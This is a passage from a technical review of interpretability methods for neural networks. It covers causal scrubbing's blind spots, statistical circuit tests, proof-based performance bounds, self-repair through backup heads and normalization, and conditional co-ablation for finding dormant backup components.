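The method can't distinguish explanations that describe the same function. If part of a network sorts a list, the explanation "this part sorts" passes no matter which sorting algorithm the part uses. In a test with a program that computes a true-or-false property of two digits, an explanation that reduced several steps to one also had a loss of 0. The problem is most serious when two algorithms give the same outputs on the test data but would give different outputs on other inputs.

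Causal scrubbing can also accept an explanation that discards something the output depends on. In another of the test programs, the last number in a list is always +1 or −1. The correct answer is the sum of the list, but the program always returns the sum plus 2, so its average error is 2. Now take the false explanation that the last number is irrelevant. Resampling that number has these effects:

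| Original → resampled | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| +1 → −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 → +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation passes. Here the changes in error cancel across inputs rather than across components. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends checking the loss on each input instead of the average, and says the problem should arise mainly in models that perform poorly on the task. Comparing the scrubbed output with the program's original output would also expose the mistake, because the output changes by 2 in half the cases.

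In an online comment on the work, a reader suggested treating causal scrubbing as a way to compute one demanding prediction of an explanation. Failing the test is then strong evidence against the explanation, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because false explanations can make true predictions.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

None of these tests says how large a change has to be before it counts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, address this with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

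- *Equivalence*: on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence*: after the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an example is unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit changes its performance more than removing an unnecessary connection would.

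The minimality test estimates the effect of an unnecessary connection by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the connections that the path added. This estimate replaces an arbitrary cutoff for "no effect". The test assumes that a random path is unnecessary, which might not be true in a network with many redundant parts.

They tested six known circuits, including two from compiled transformers, whose true circuits are known.

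| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The independence test is the most relevant to wrongly discarded components. In the three circuits that failed it, the discarded parts still carried information related to the full model's performance. The test can't show which parts carry this information, or whether it concerns the task or something incidental, such as some names being more likely than others.

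Passing the equivalence and independence tests is less informative than failing them. A circuit passes when the data contain no clear evidence against it, so a flawed circuit can pass if the test is too weak to detect the problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

The circuits also contained unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the year circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit without making either less faithful. Even so, both circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 90% of the full model's connections.

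When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a matched prompt, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the indirect object circuit or only the year circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. Ablating only a circuit may do more damage because it mixes activations from two prompts and gives the network conflicting signals, while ablating the entire model takes all activations from the second prompt. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

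### Can the component carry the computation to another prompt?

A researcher can also discard the wrong components by giving one component too large a role. If one head appears to select which operation the model performs, there seems to be little reason to look for that step elsewhere. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such claims in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke looked for four kinds of evidence:

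1. Zeroing the head damages the behavior.
2. A simple classifier can read task information from the head's activation.
3. Restoring the head's original activation repairs the damage on the same prompt.
4. Moving the activation to a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

One head in Qwen2.5-7B met the first three conditions on questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Zeroing a set of five heads that included it reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. Restoring this head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it.

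Quirke then moved the activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. This rise was not specific to addition, because an activation from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised the corresponding log-probability by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something general about its source prompt.

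In the other representative cases, no head or group of heads transferred a computation cleanly either. In most of these cases, the moved activation had almost no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type.

Despite these failures, the models may still have a movable representation of the operation. To check whether the method could detect one, Quirke injected a direction already known to encode a task. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. An override succeeded only in a tiny transformer trained for the purpose, and in only one of three training runs. The operation might be spread across several heads, or carried by MLPs, which these tests did not cover. A researcher who stopped after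 the first three kinds of evidence might have left those components out.

### Proofs that bound every discarded part

The strictest test is a mathematical proof, because it has to cover the worst case, which an adversarial search may miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least some value. The proof sets everything unexplained to whatever values would hurt performance most, which they describe as *pessimal ablation*.

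Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. The position of the numbers barely matters. When they zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%.

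In an ordinary ablation study, that result would be enough to call that part irrelevant. A proof must also show that the discarded parts could not have changed the answer on any input it counts as correct. For example, the last number also affects the output directly, without passing through the head. Some of the proofs replace this contribution with the most harmful one any last number could make. This avoids checking every pair of last number and maximum, but it lowers the accuracy the proofs can guarantee.

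| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyze the head and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also take worst cases over parts of each | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications with cruder error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

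The last two proofs make the same simplifications. They differ mainly in how tightly they bound the resulting errors, and that tightness alone determines whether the guarantee is useful.

Unstructured noise makes tight bounds hard to prove. A proof that uses only the size of each discarded term, and not its sign, must allow for all the terms having the same sign. A thousand terms of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 10. For P and Q, it has to allow for 10 when the true sum is 0. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which proves claims about small neighborhoods around an input, keeps the largest interaction terms and replaces the others with a bound equal to the sum of their absolute values. Such a bound prevents cancellation from making P and Q look irrelevant, but it overestimates the total whenever terms cancel.

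The errors then grow as they pass through the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule for one layer:

error after layer l ≤ K · (error before layer l) + new error from layer l

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, the bound on an initial error could grow about a thousandfold, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues found the same problem within a single attention head, whose attention scores come from a product of four matrices. One simple pattern dominates that product, about 620 times larger than the next, so simplifying the product causes little error. But when they simplified the matrices separately, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Multiplying the matrices first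 would prevent this, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

A better explanation can reduce the computation needed for a proof, because it replaces worst-case assumptions with known structure. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares explanations of networks trained on an algebraic task on this basis, since a more complete explanation should give a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof.

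Scaling the approach to language models has been difficult. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features. At each MLP neuron, the proof keeps the feature with the largest effect and bounds the effects of the others. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate its effects raised this to 80%, but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but still don't guarantee anything about the whole model.

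Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior. Such estimates would take much less computation if they treated the discarded terms as independent, but they would then understate the combined effect of small terms that consistently push in the same direction.

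## Why does removing an important component sometimes change so little?

In GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output during indirect object identification. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once to check for other heads doing the same job, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup name movers that had done little before took over copying the name.

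Researchers call this *self-repair*: a change in later components that offsets the loss of an ablated one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the gap between two measurements:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the total effect of ablating a head on the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda describe as downstream breakage, because later components did worse without the head.

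This definition covers only a head's direct contribution to the answer, so it would miss compensation for a head that works entirely through other heads, such as one that influences where the name movers attend.

### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and searching again for heads with a direct effect. They kept the eight with the largest effects. In the intact model, only four of these behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model developed backups because it was trained with dropout.

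McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect of each ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer removes its contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. But it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

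To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. When they ablated a middle layer, the changes in later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2 small.

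Only some of this compensation came from attention layers contributing more. In the intact model, late MLPs lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, and they lowered it less once an attention layer promoting that answer was removed. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. At that layer, nearly all of it came from MLPs lowering the logit less, and very little from other attention layers.

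Both studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training dataset, and replaced each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama 7B. Since a head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they often restricted the analysis to the 2% of tokens where that effect was highest.

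For many heads in the later layers, the components after them partly made up for their removal. The amount of this self-repair varied between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes these components more than made up for the loss, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that did not clearly correlate with the effects of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation" and identified two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

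### Normalization enlarges what remains

Even heads in the last attention layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In this model, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last heads.

A small example shows how normalization can compensate. Suppose the final residual stream has 6 units in the direction of the correct answer and 8 units at right angles to it. Its length is √(36 + 64) = 10. If normalization divides by this length, the signal for the answer is 6/10 = 0.60. Now remove a head that wrote 3 of the 6 units. With the divisor fixed at 10, the signal would fall to 3/10 = 0.30. But the stream is now shorter, with a length of √(9 + 64) = 8.54, so the signal is 3/8.54 = 0.35. Normalization has made up for 0.05 of the lost 0.30, or about one sixth. (The usual divisors differ from the length by a constant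 factor, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Rushing and Nanda give the general formula for a head with nothing after it but normalization. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

In the example, S/S′ is 1.17. The first term is the gain from enlarging the existing signal, 0.17 × 0.60 = 0.10. The second is the head's lost contribution, which normalization also enlarges, 1.17 × (−0.30) = −0.35. They add up to −0.25, the fall from 0.60 to 0.35. Because the first term scales with the whole logit, a small change in the divisor can matter. If two tokens' logits differ by 10, a ratio of 1.02 increases the gap by 0.2.

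The stream tends to shrink because heads often write in the same directions as other components, especially when they promote the same next token. On the 2% of tokens where one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M had its highest direct effect, resample ablation of that head reduced the divisor in 90.66% of cases, mean ablation in 98.75%, and zero ablation in all of them.

Because of normalization, removing a head that writes toward the right answer can even strengthen the signal for that answer. Suppose that, in the same stream of 6 units toward the answer and 8 at right angles to it, a head had written 1 of the 6 and 6 of the 8. Removing the head leaves 5 and 2, so the signal rises from 6/10 = 0.60 to 5/5.39 = 0.93. Rushing and Nanda observed rises of this kind when they zeroed another head in Pythia-160M's last layer. A researcher who looked only at the ablation result might think the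 head had been working against the answer.

Researchers estimate that, across many layers and models, normalization makes up for about 30% of an attention head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. On some tokens this compensation was many times larger than the direct effect, so they capped each token's share between 0% and 100% before averaging. They acknowledge that the 30% average could partly reflect normalization outweighing the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. They treat the estimate as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

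No other component takes over the head's work here, because the division happens in every run. This enlargement can also make a pruned circuit look sufficient. To limit it, Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping the divisor at its original value, or at least avoiding zero ablation.

### Heads and neurons that write against the answer

The second mechanism involves components that normally counteract the one being removed. Suppose P adds 1 to the correct logit, and a later component N subtracts 0.7 in response to P's output. Together they contribute 0.3. If P is removed, N stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The definition above counts this as 0.7 of self-repair, even though N did nothing new to compensate. Rushing and Nanda call N's normal subtraction *erasure* and its disappearance *anti-erasure*.

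The best-known example is *copy suppression*, which Callum McDougall and colleagues identified in head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. This head lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. It is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object identification task. Removing the name movers that promote "Mary" weakens that prediction, so the head subtracts less from its logit. Rushing and Nanda cite this as a partial explanation of the backup behavior that Wang and colleagues saw.

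Individual neurons can also compensate for a removed attention head. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron in that layer that offset the most damage. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised it. In a similar test on Llama 7B, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested.

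The most helpful neurons differed from one token to the next. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that around 40% of the neurons in the last MLP layer changed by small amounts that mostly canceled out. Listing a few erasing neurons would therefore not fully describe how the layer responds to the removal.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why it matters whether a later component erases an earlier component's output or takes over its role. In the model, a component x carries a value u to an output y, and a later step f adds its own contribution, so y = x + f.

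| | f while x is intact | f when x is set to 0 | y in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 |
| Taking over | 0 | u | u |

Removing x makes no difference in either case. With erasure, the ablation correctly shows that x has no net influence, since nothing x writes ever affects y. With taking over, the ablation fails to show that x supplies the entire output of the intact network. When erasure is only partial, ablation still gives the correct net influence. Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3, which is what P contributes after N has responded. The direct effect of 1 overstates how much the answer depends on P.

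Components often oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. OLMo 7B learned this pattern during training. It was absent 5% of the way through and had started to appear by 21%.

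Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution as the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of what was missing, especially early in the network. This looks like repair, but they caution that a separate mechanism could be responsible, and that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state it never normally enters. They suggest that layers write several candidate features and the next layer cancels the inappropriate ones, but they did not test this directly.

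These results concern the directions in which layers write, so they don't measure how much the opposition repairs the answer's logit. They also can't explain the original backup heads, because those were found in GPT-2, one of the two model families without the pattern.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares the network only with and without a component. If a later component contributes more after the removal, it may have switched on, or it may have been responding in proportion to the signal all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the signal gradually.

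Researchers asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. When they set these neurons to the values they took on the partner statement, the models' preference for the right verdict shrank by 53–57%.

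Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, they define the neuron's activation at dose λ as

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

At a dose of +1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it favors neither verdict, and at −1 it has its value on the partner statement. Any replacement value v, including those used in ordinary ablations, corresponds to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement, 1 on its false partner, and 4 on average across a dataset.

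| Replacement | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Dataset mean | 4 | +0.5 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 |
| Value from the partner | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

In this example, mean ablation removes only part of the signal, and zero ablation pushes the neuron past its value for the opposite verdict. Resampling is less predictable because a replacement from another true statement would barely change the neuron, whereas one from a false statement would nearly reverse its signal. The dose also depends on how much a neuron's activation differs between the two statements. When the difference is small, even mean ablation can be an extreme dose, and in the experiments its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1.

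Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later parts of the network contributed at each dose. They chose neurons and other directions in the weights that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". With the core held at a given dose, they replaced one direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had shifted the core by a matching amount. The resulting fall in the model's preference for the right verdict is the direction's contribution, E. A positive E means that the direction was supporting the right verdict, and a negative E that it was opposing it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose the law

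E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is a direction's contribution when the core carries no signal either way. The slope, γ, is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, because its contribution shifts toward the right verdict as the core's signal for that verdict weakens. A direction with a positive slope is a *relay*, because its contribution weakens along with the core's signal.

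One neuron in Qwen that suppresses the word "false" has an intercept of about −1.79 and a slope of about −1.16. The law predicts contributions of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 when the core is fully reversed. The neuron opposes the right verdict throughout this range, but less strongly as the core is reversed, which would look like compensation in an ordinary ablation. Some directions do switch from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. For a neuron in Gemma that promotes "wrong", the sum of its contributions on the true and false statements went from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 when the core was reversed.

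Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though the ratio depends partly on which directions the researchers selected. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. Counterweights also appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so that stage of training did not create them.

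The strength of a slope could be partly estimated from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes to matches the directions each later part reads from. Ranking the later parts by this measure gave a similar order to ranking them by slope, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The measure doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it tracks a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope.

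They then returned to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, treating two name movers in layer 9 as the core and varying their dose on 300 pairs of sentences with the names exchanged. Of ten heads in later layers that could respond, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers and the third name mover. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next steepest.

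Two of the other three heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining head, the second negative name mover, had a curved response. It receives much of the core's signal through the copy-suppression head, and its response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled that head along with the core.

One explanation is that what looks like self-repair comes from a constant opposition between the core and the parts that compensate for it, which an ablation removes. Those parts respond to the core in every run, so none of them has to detect a loss and switch on.

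The evidence that the response is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it is linear. The doses used to test the linear law lay between those used to fit it, so any smooth curve through the same points would predict the test responses fairly well. Straight segments joining neighboring measurements fitted the test doses about four times better than the law did, and a quadratic curve fitted them about six times better. The curvature was small, and allowing for it hardly changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law fails.

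The study is also narrow. It tested the four larger models on one task and read the answer at one token, and the directions were chosen because their effects on words were easy to interpret. The GPT-2 small result covers ten heads and depends on some details of the method. With different reference values, all ten heads qualify. Leaving the intact model's measurement out of the fit disqualifies two of the later heads and qualifies a head that the core cannot influence.

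### One mechanism or several?

Ahmad and colleagues say self-repair has a single explanation, which seems to contradict Rushing and Nanda. They disagree most clearly about normalization. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's earlier figure of about 30%.

The two percentages measure different things, since the 30% is a share of an ablated head's direct effect and the 4.5% is a share of the change in a later neuron's contribution. More importantly, Rushing and Nanda removed a head's normal output, which tends to shorten the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped in a value pointing toward the opposite verdict, which need not shorten it. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the divisor usually changed by only a few percent within the natural range of doses, so normalization could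 have little effect. They examined one neuron in each of three models, and the 4.5% came from a dose far outside that range. In half the cases, the change in the divisor would have moved the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction.

They also point out that the Gemma neuron switched from opposition to support, which dividing by a different positive number cannot cause. This is a good reason to think that normalization did not create their counterweights, but normalization may still matter when someone deletes a head. Ahmad and colleagues agree that it has a real effect there and recommend controlling for it.

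The studies support at least two mechanisms. One is normalization, which offsets part of the loss even for a head in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later neuron could have been opposing it. The other is released opposition, in which later heads and neurons that had been counteracting a component do so less once it is removed. Where such later components exist, released opposition may explain much of the remaining compensation. It may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. If each resampled activation produces a change of a different size, a later component that responds with a fixed slope will seem to repair a lot on one token and little on another. Ahmad and colleagues derive this explanation from their law but have not tested it on the earlier data.

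Neither mechanism requires the model to have learned to repair itself. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that it had, but came to suspect that self-repair is a side effect. They discuss a broader idea, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, under which many layers gradually reduce the error in a prediction held in the residual stream. If an early head is removed, later heads can then reduce the error that it would have reduced.

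Some evidence fits this idea. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less toward the answer as they added more of its own output to its input. However, models did not seem to compensate for losing heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence, although Rushing and Nanda describe this observation as anecdotal. McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, that training occasionally damages components and so favors models that can work without them.

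Whether compensating parts were active beforehand remains partly open, because a straight-line response is possible either way. In the four-component network from earlier, B = 3s − A. If A is multiplied by λ, B contributes 3 − 3λ toward the correct answer, which follows the law exactly, with an intercept of 3 and a slope of −3. Yet B contributes nothing at a dose of +1, when A is unchanged, so a dormant backup can also offset changes in A exactly.

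Ahmad and colleagues report a case close to this, a neuron in Mistral that promotes "wrong" and whose fit has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. On the fitted line, its average contribution is 0.002 in the intact model and 0.188 when the core is reversed. The neuron therefore responds to the core but barely opposes the verdict in the intact model. The same question remains open for the backup name movers. Their slopes are negative, but a head that helps slightly at first and more after an ablation would also have a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not rule out components that become active only under ablation.

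Partial repair may do little to hinder the search for a circuit. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after repair has reduced their measured effects. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded, because the amount of repair differs between them. The argument also depends on repair being incomplete, but the 5% loss after removing all three name movers shows that repair can be nearly complete on a narrow task.

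## How can a dormant backup be told apart from an irrelevant component?

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues worked out why measurements of the intact model can miss such heads and developed a systematic way to search for them.

### Identical in the intact model

In the four-component network, removing only the backup B or only the unconnected D leaves the score unchanged. But the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when a component's activation changes slightly, is 2 (the value of C) for B and 0 for D. Many attribution methods would still estimate an effect of 0 for both, because they multiply a component's gradient by its activation, and B's activation is 0 while A is present.

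Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can have a gradient of zero as well. To see how, suppose that B and D both equal 3s on every input, and that A now controls whether B reaches the output:

q = A² / 9

output = C · (A + (1 − q) · B)

A is always 3 or −3 in the intact network, so q is 1 and B contributes nothing. Removing A reduces q to 0, and B then supplies the whole answer.

| Measurement | B | D |
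|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact network | 3s | 3s |
| Gradient in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in score when removed alone | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in score when removed after A | 6 | 0 |

No score calculated from a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can rank B above D. But this proof applies only to measurements taken on one component at a time, at its usual activation. Reading the equations would reveal B's role, and comparing components with one another might too. Real backups also tend to have some effect in the intact model, so experiments are needed to find out how much these measurements miss in practice.

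### Measuring every component twice

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, starts with a *primary set* S, a group of components that the researcher already believes to be important. It then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate component u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
3. Remove all of S at once and record the new logits.
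4. With S still missing, remove each candidate in turn and record the further change, δ(u | S).
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew.

growth(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

E measures the size of a change v in the logits. It is the average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Changes to the logits of likely tokens therefore get more weight. If a change adds the same amount to every logit, E is zero, because the predictions stay the same. Computing E doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

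This example uses the original four-component network, with A as the primary set and the fall in score in place of E. Removing B doesn't lower the score while A is present but lowers it by 6 once A is gone, so B's growth is 6. Removing D doesn't lower the score in either case, so its growth is 0. Setting C to zero lowers the score by 6 whether or not A is present, so its growth is also 0. Zero growth therefore means only that a component isn't a backup for this primary set, and the component may still be essential.

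The growth comes from *interactions*, meaning effects of a joint removal that the separate removals don't predict. For two components,

I(u, s) = δ(u, s) − δ(u) − δ(s)

where δ(u, s) is the effect of removing both. For A and B this is 6 − 0 − 0 = 6. The interaction of a larger group is whatever remains after subtracting the effects and interactions of all the smaller groups inside it. Gong and colleagues show that

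δ(u | S) = δ(u) + Σ I(u, s) + Σ I(u, s, s′) + …

where the sums run over single members of S, pairs of members, and so on. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions, and step 4 captures their total without measuring any of them separately. For 141 candidate heads, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, compared with 567 for measuring only the interactions between two heads. The drawback is that interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the total.

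### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using sentences on which the intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57. Setting the three name movers to zero lowered this average by only 0.28, and removing only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 predicted by adding up their individual effects.

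They judged each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking scores 0.5. Among the intact-model scores they compared in their main test, a corrected gradient method introduced in *AtP* (2024) performed best.

| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Corrected gradient in the intact model | 0.665 |
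| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the corrected gradient | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters far more than choosing between gradients and ablations. The ranking is less precise at the top than one might expect from 0.941, because most of the 141 candidates are easy to rule out. Only four of the eight known backups are among the eight highest-ranked heads, and about six are in the top 20.

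The result also depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, the damage from removing them, and the size of the resulting change in the output. Using these sets as the primary set gave a ROC-AUC of about 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered their ROC-AUC to 0.74, while one name mover alone reached 0.94. Leaving some of the right heads out of the primary set may therefore do less harm than including unrelated ones.

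This test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. It contained five heads that attend to the correct name and copy names but contribute little to the answer. Three of them were known backups. Conditional co-ablation found these five heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

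Two measurements of the intact model did nearly as well on the original list, or better. Ranking heads by their attention to the correct name scored 0.96, but this requires knowing in advance what a name mover does. Ranking them by how closely their activity varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93. Neither result contradicts the proof, which doesn't cover attention patterns or comparisons between components. However, heads with correlated activity don't necessarily work together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) found, in one model, a statistically real cluster of heads whose removal improved the model's predictions.

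To check that the selected heads carry out the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups. Heads other than the known backups evidently compensate too. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution by 1.11 and that of the 133 remaining heads by 1.16. The second increase probably occurred in part because the negative name movers were subtracting less.

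Adding the selected heads to a circuit without backups also made it more complete. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference in both the full model and the circuit, and incompleteness here is the gap between the two drops. This gap was 0.47 without backups, 0.24 with the selected heads and 0.50 with random heads. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal reduced it to 0.18, even though only one of those eight heads was a known backup. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the right heads. This measurement also covers only one removal, whereas Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness covers every subset of the circuit.

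### Evidence from other models

No list of known backups exists for other models, so Gong and colleagues used an indirect test on eight of them, with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had to repeat an earlier sequence of tokens. Gong and colleagues removed the four heads most involved in this task, the primary set, together with the ten heads that ranked highest for growth. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the primary set and ten random heads.

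The test shows that the method finds important heads in other models, but not that those heads are backups, since removing any head that helps with the task would add to the damage. The corrected gradient method, which doesn't remove the primary set first, did about as well, with an average ratio of 6.86 compared with 6.70 for conditional co-ablation.

Another experiment measured repair directly by freezing heads one at a time after removing each of four primary sets. Growth and measured repair were positively correlated in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The evidence supports using the method to find the name movers' backups more than using it to predict repair in general.

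The search for backups also can't begin until an analyst supplies the primary set, the components that produce the behavior. An analyst who doesn't yet know these components needs another method to find them, and errors in that step carry over into the search.

### Removing a component or restoring it

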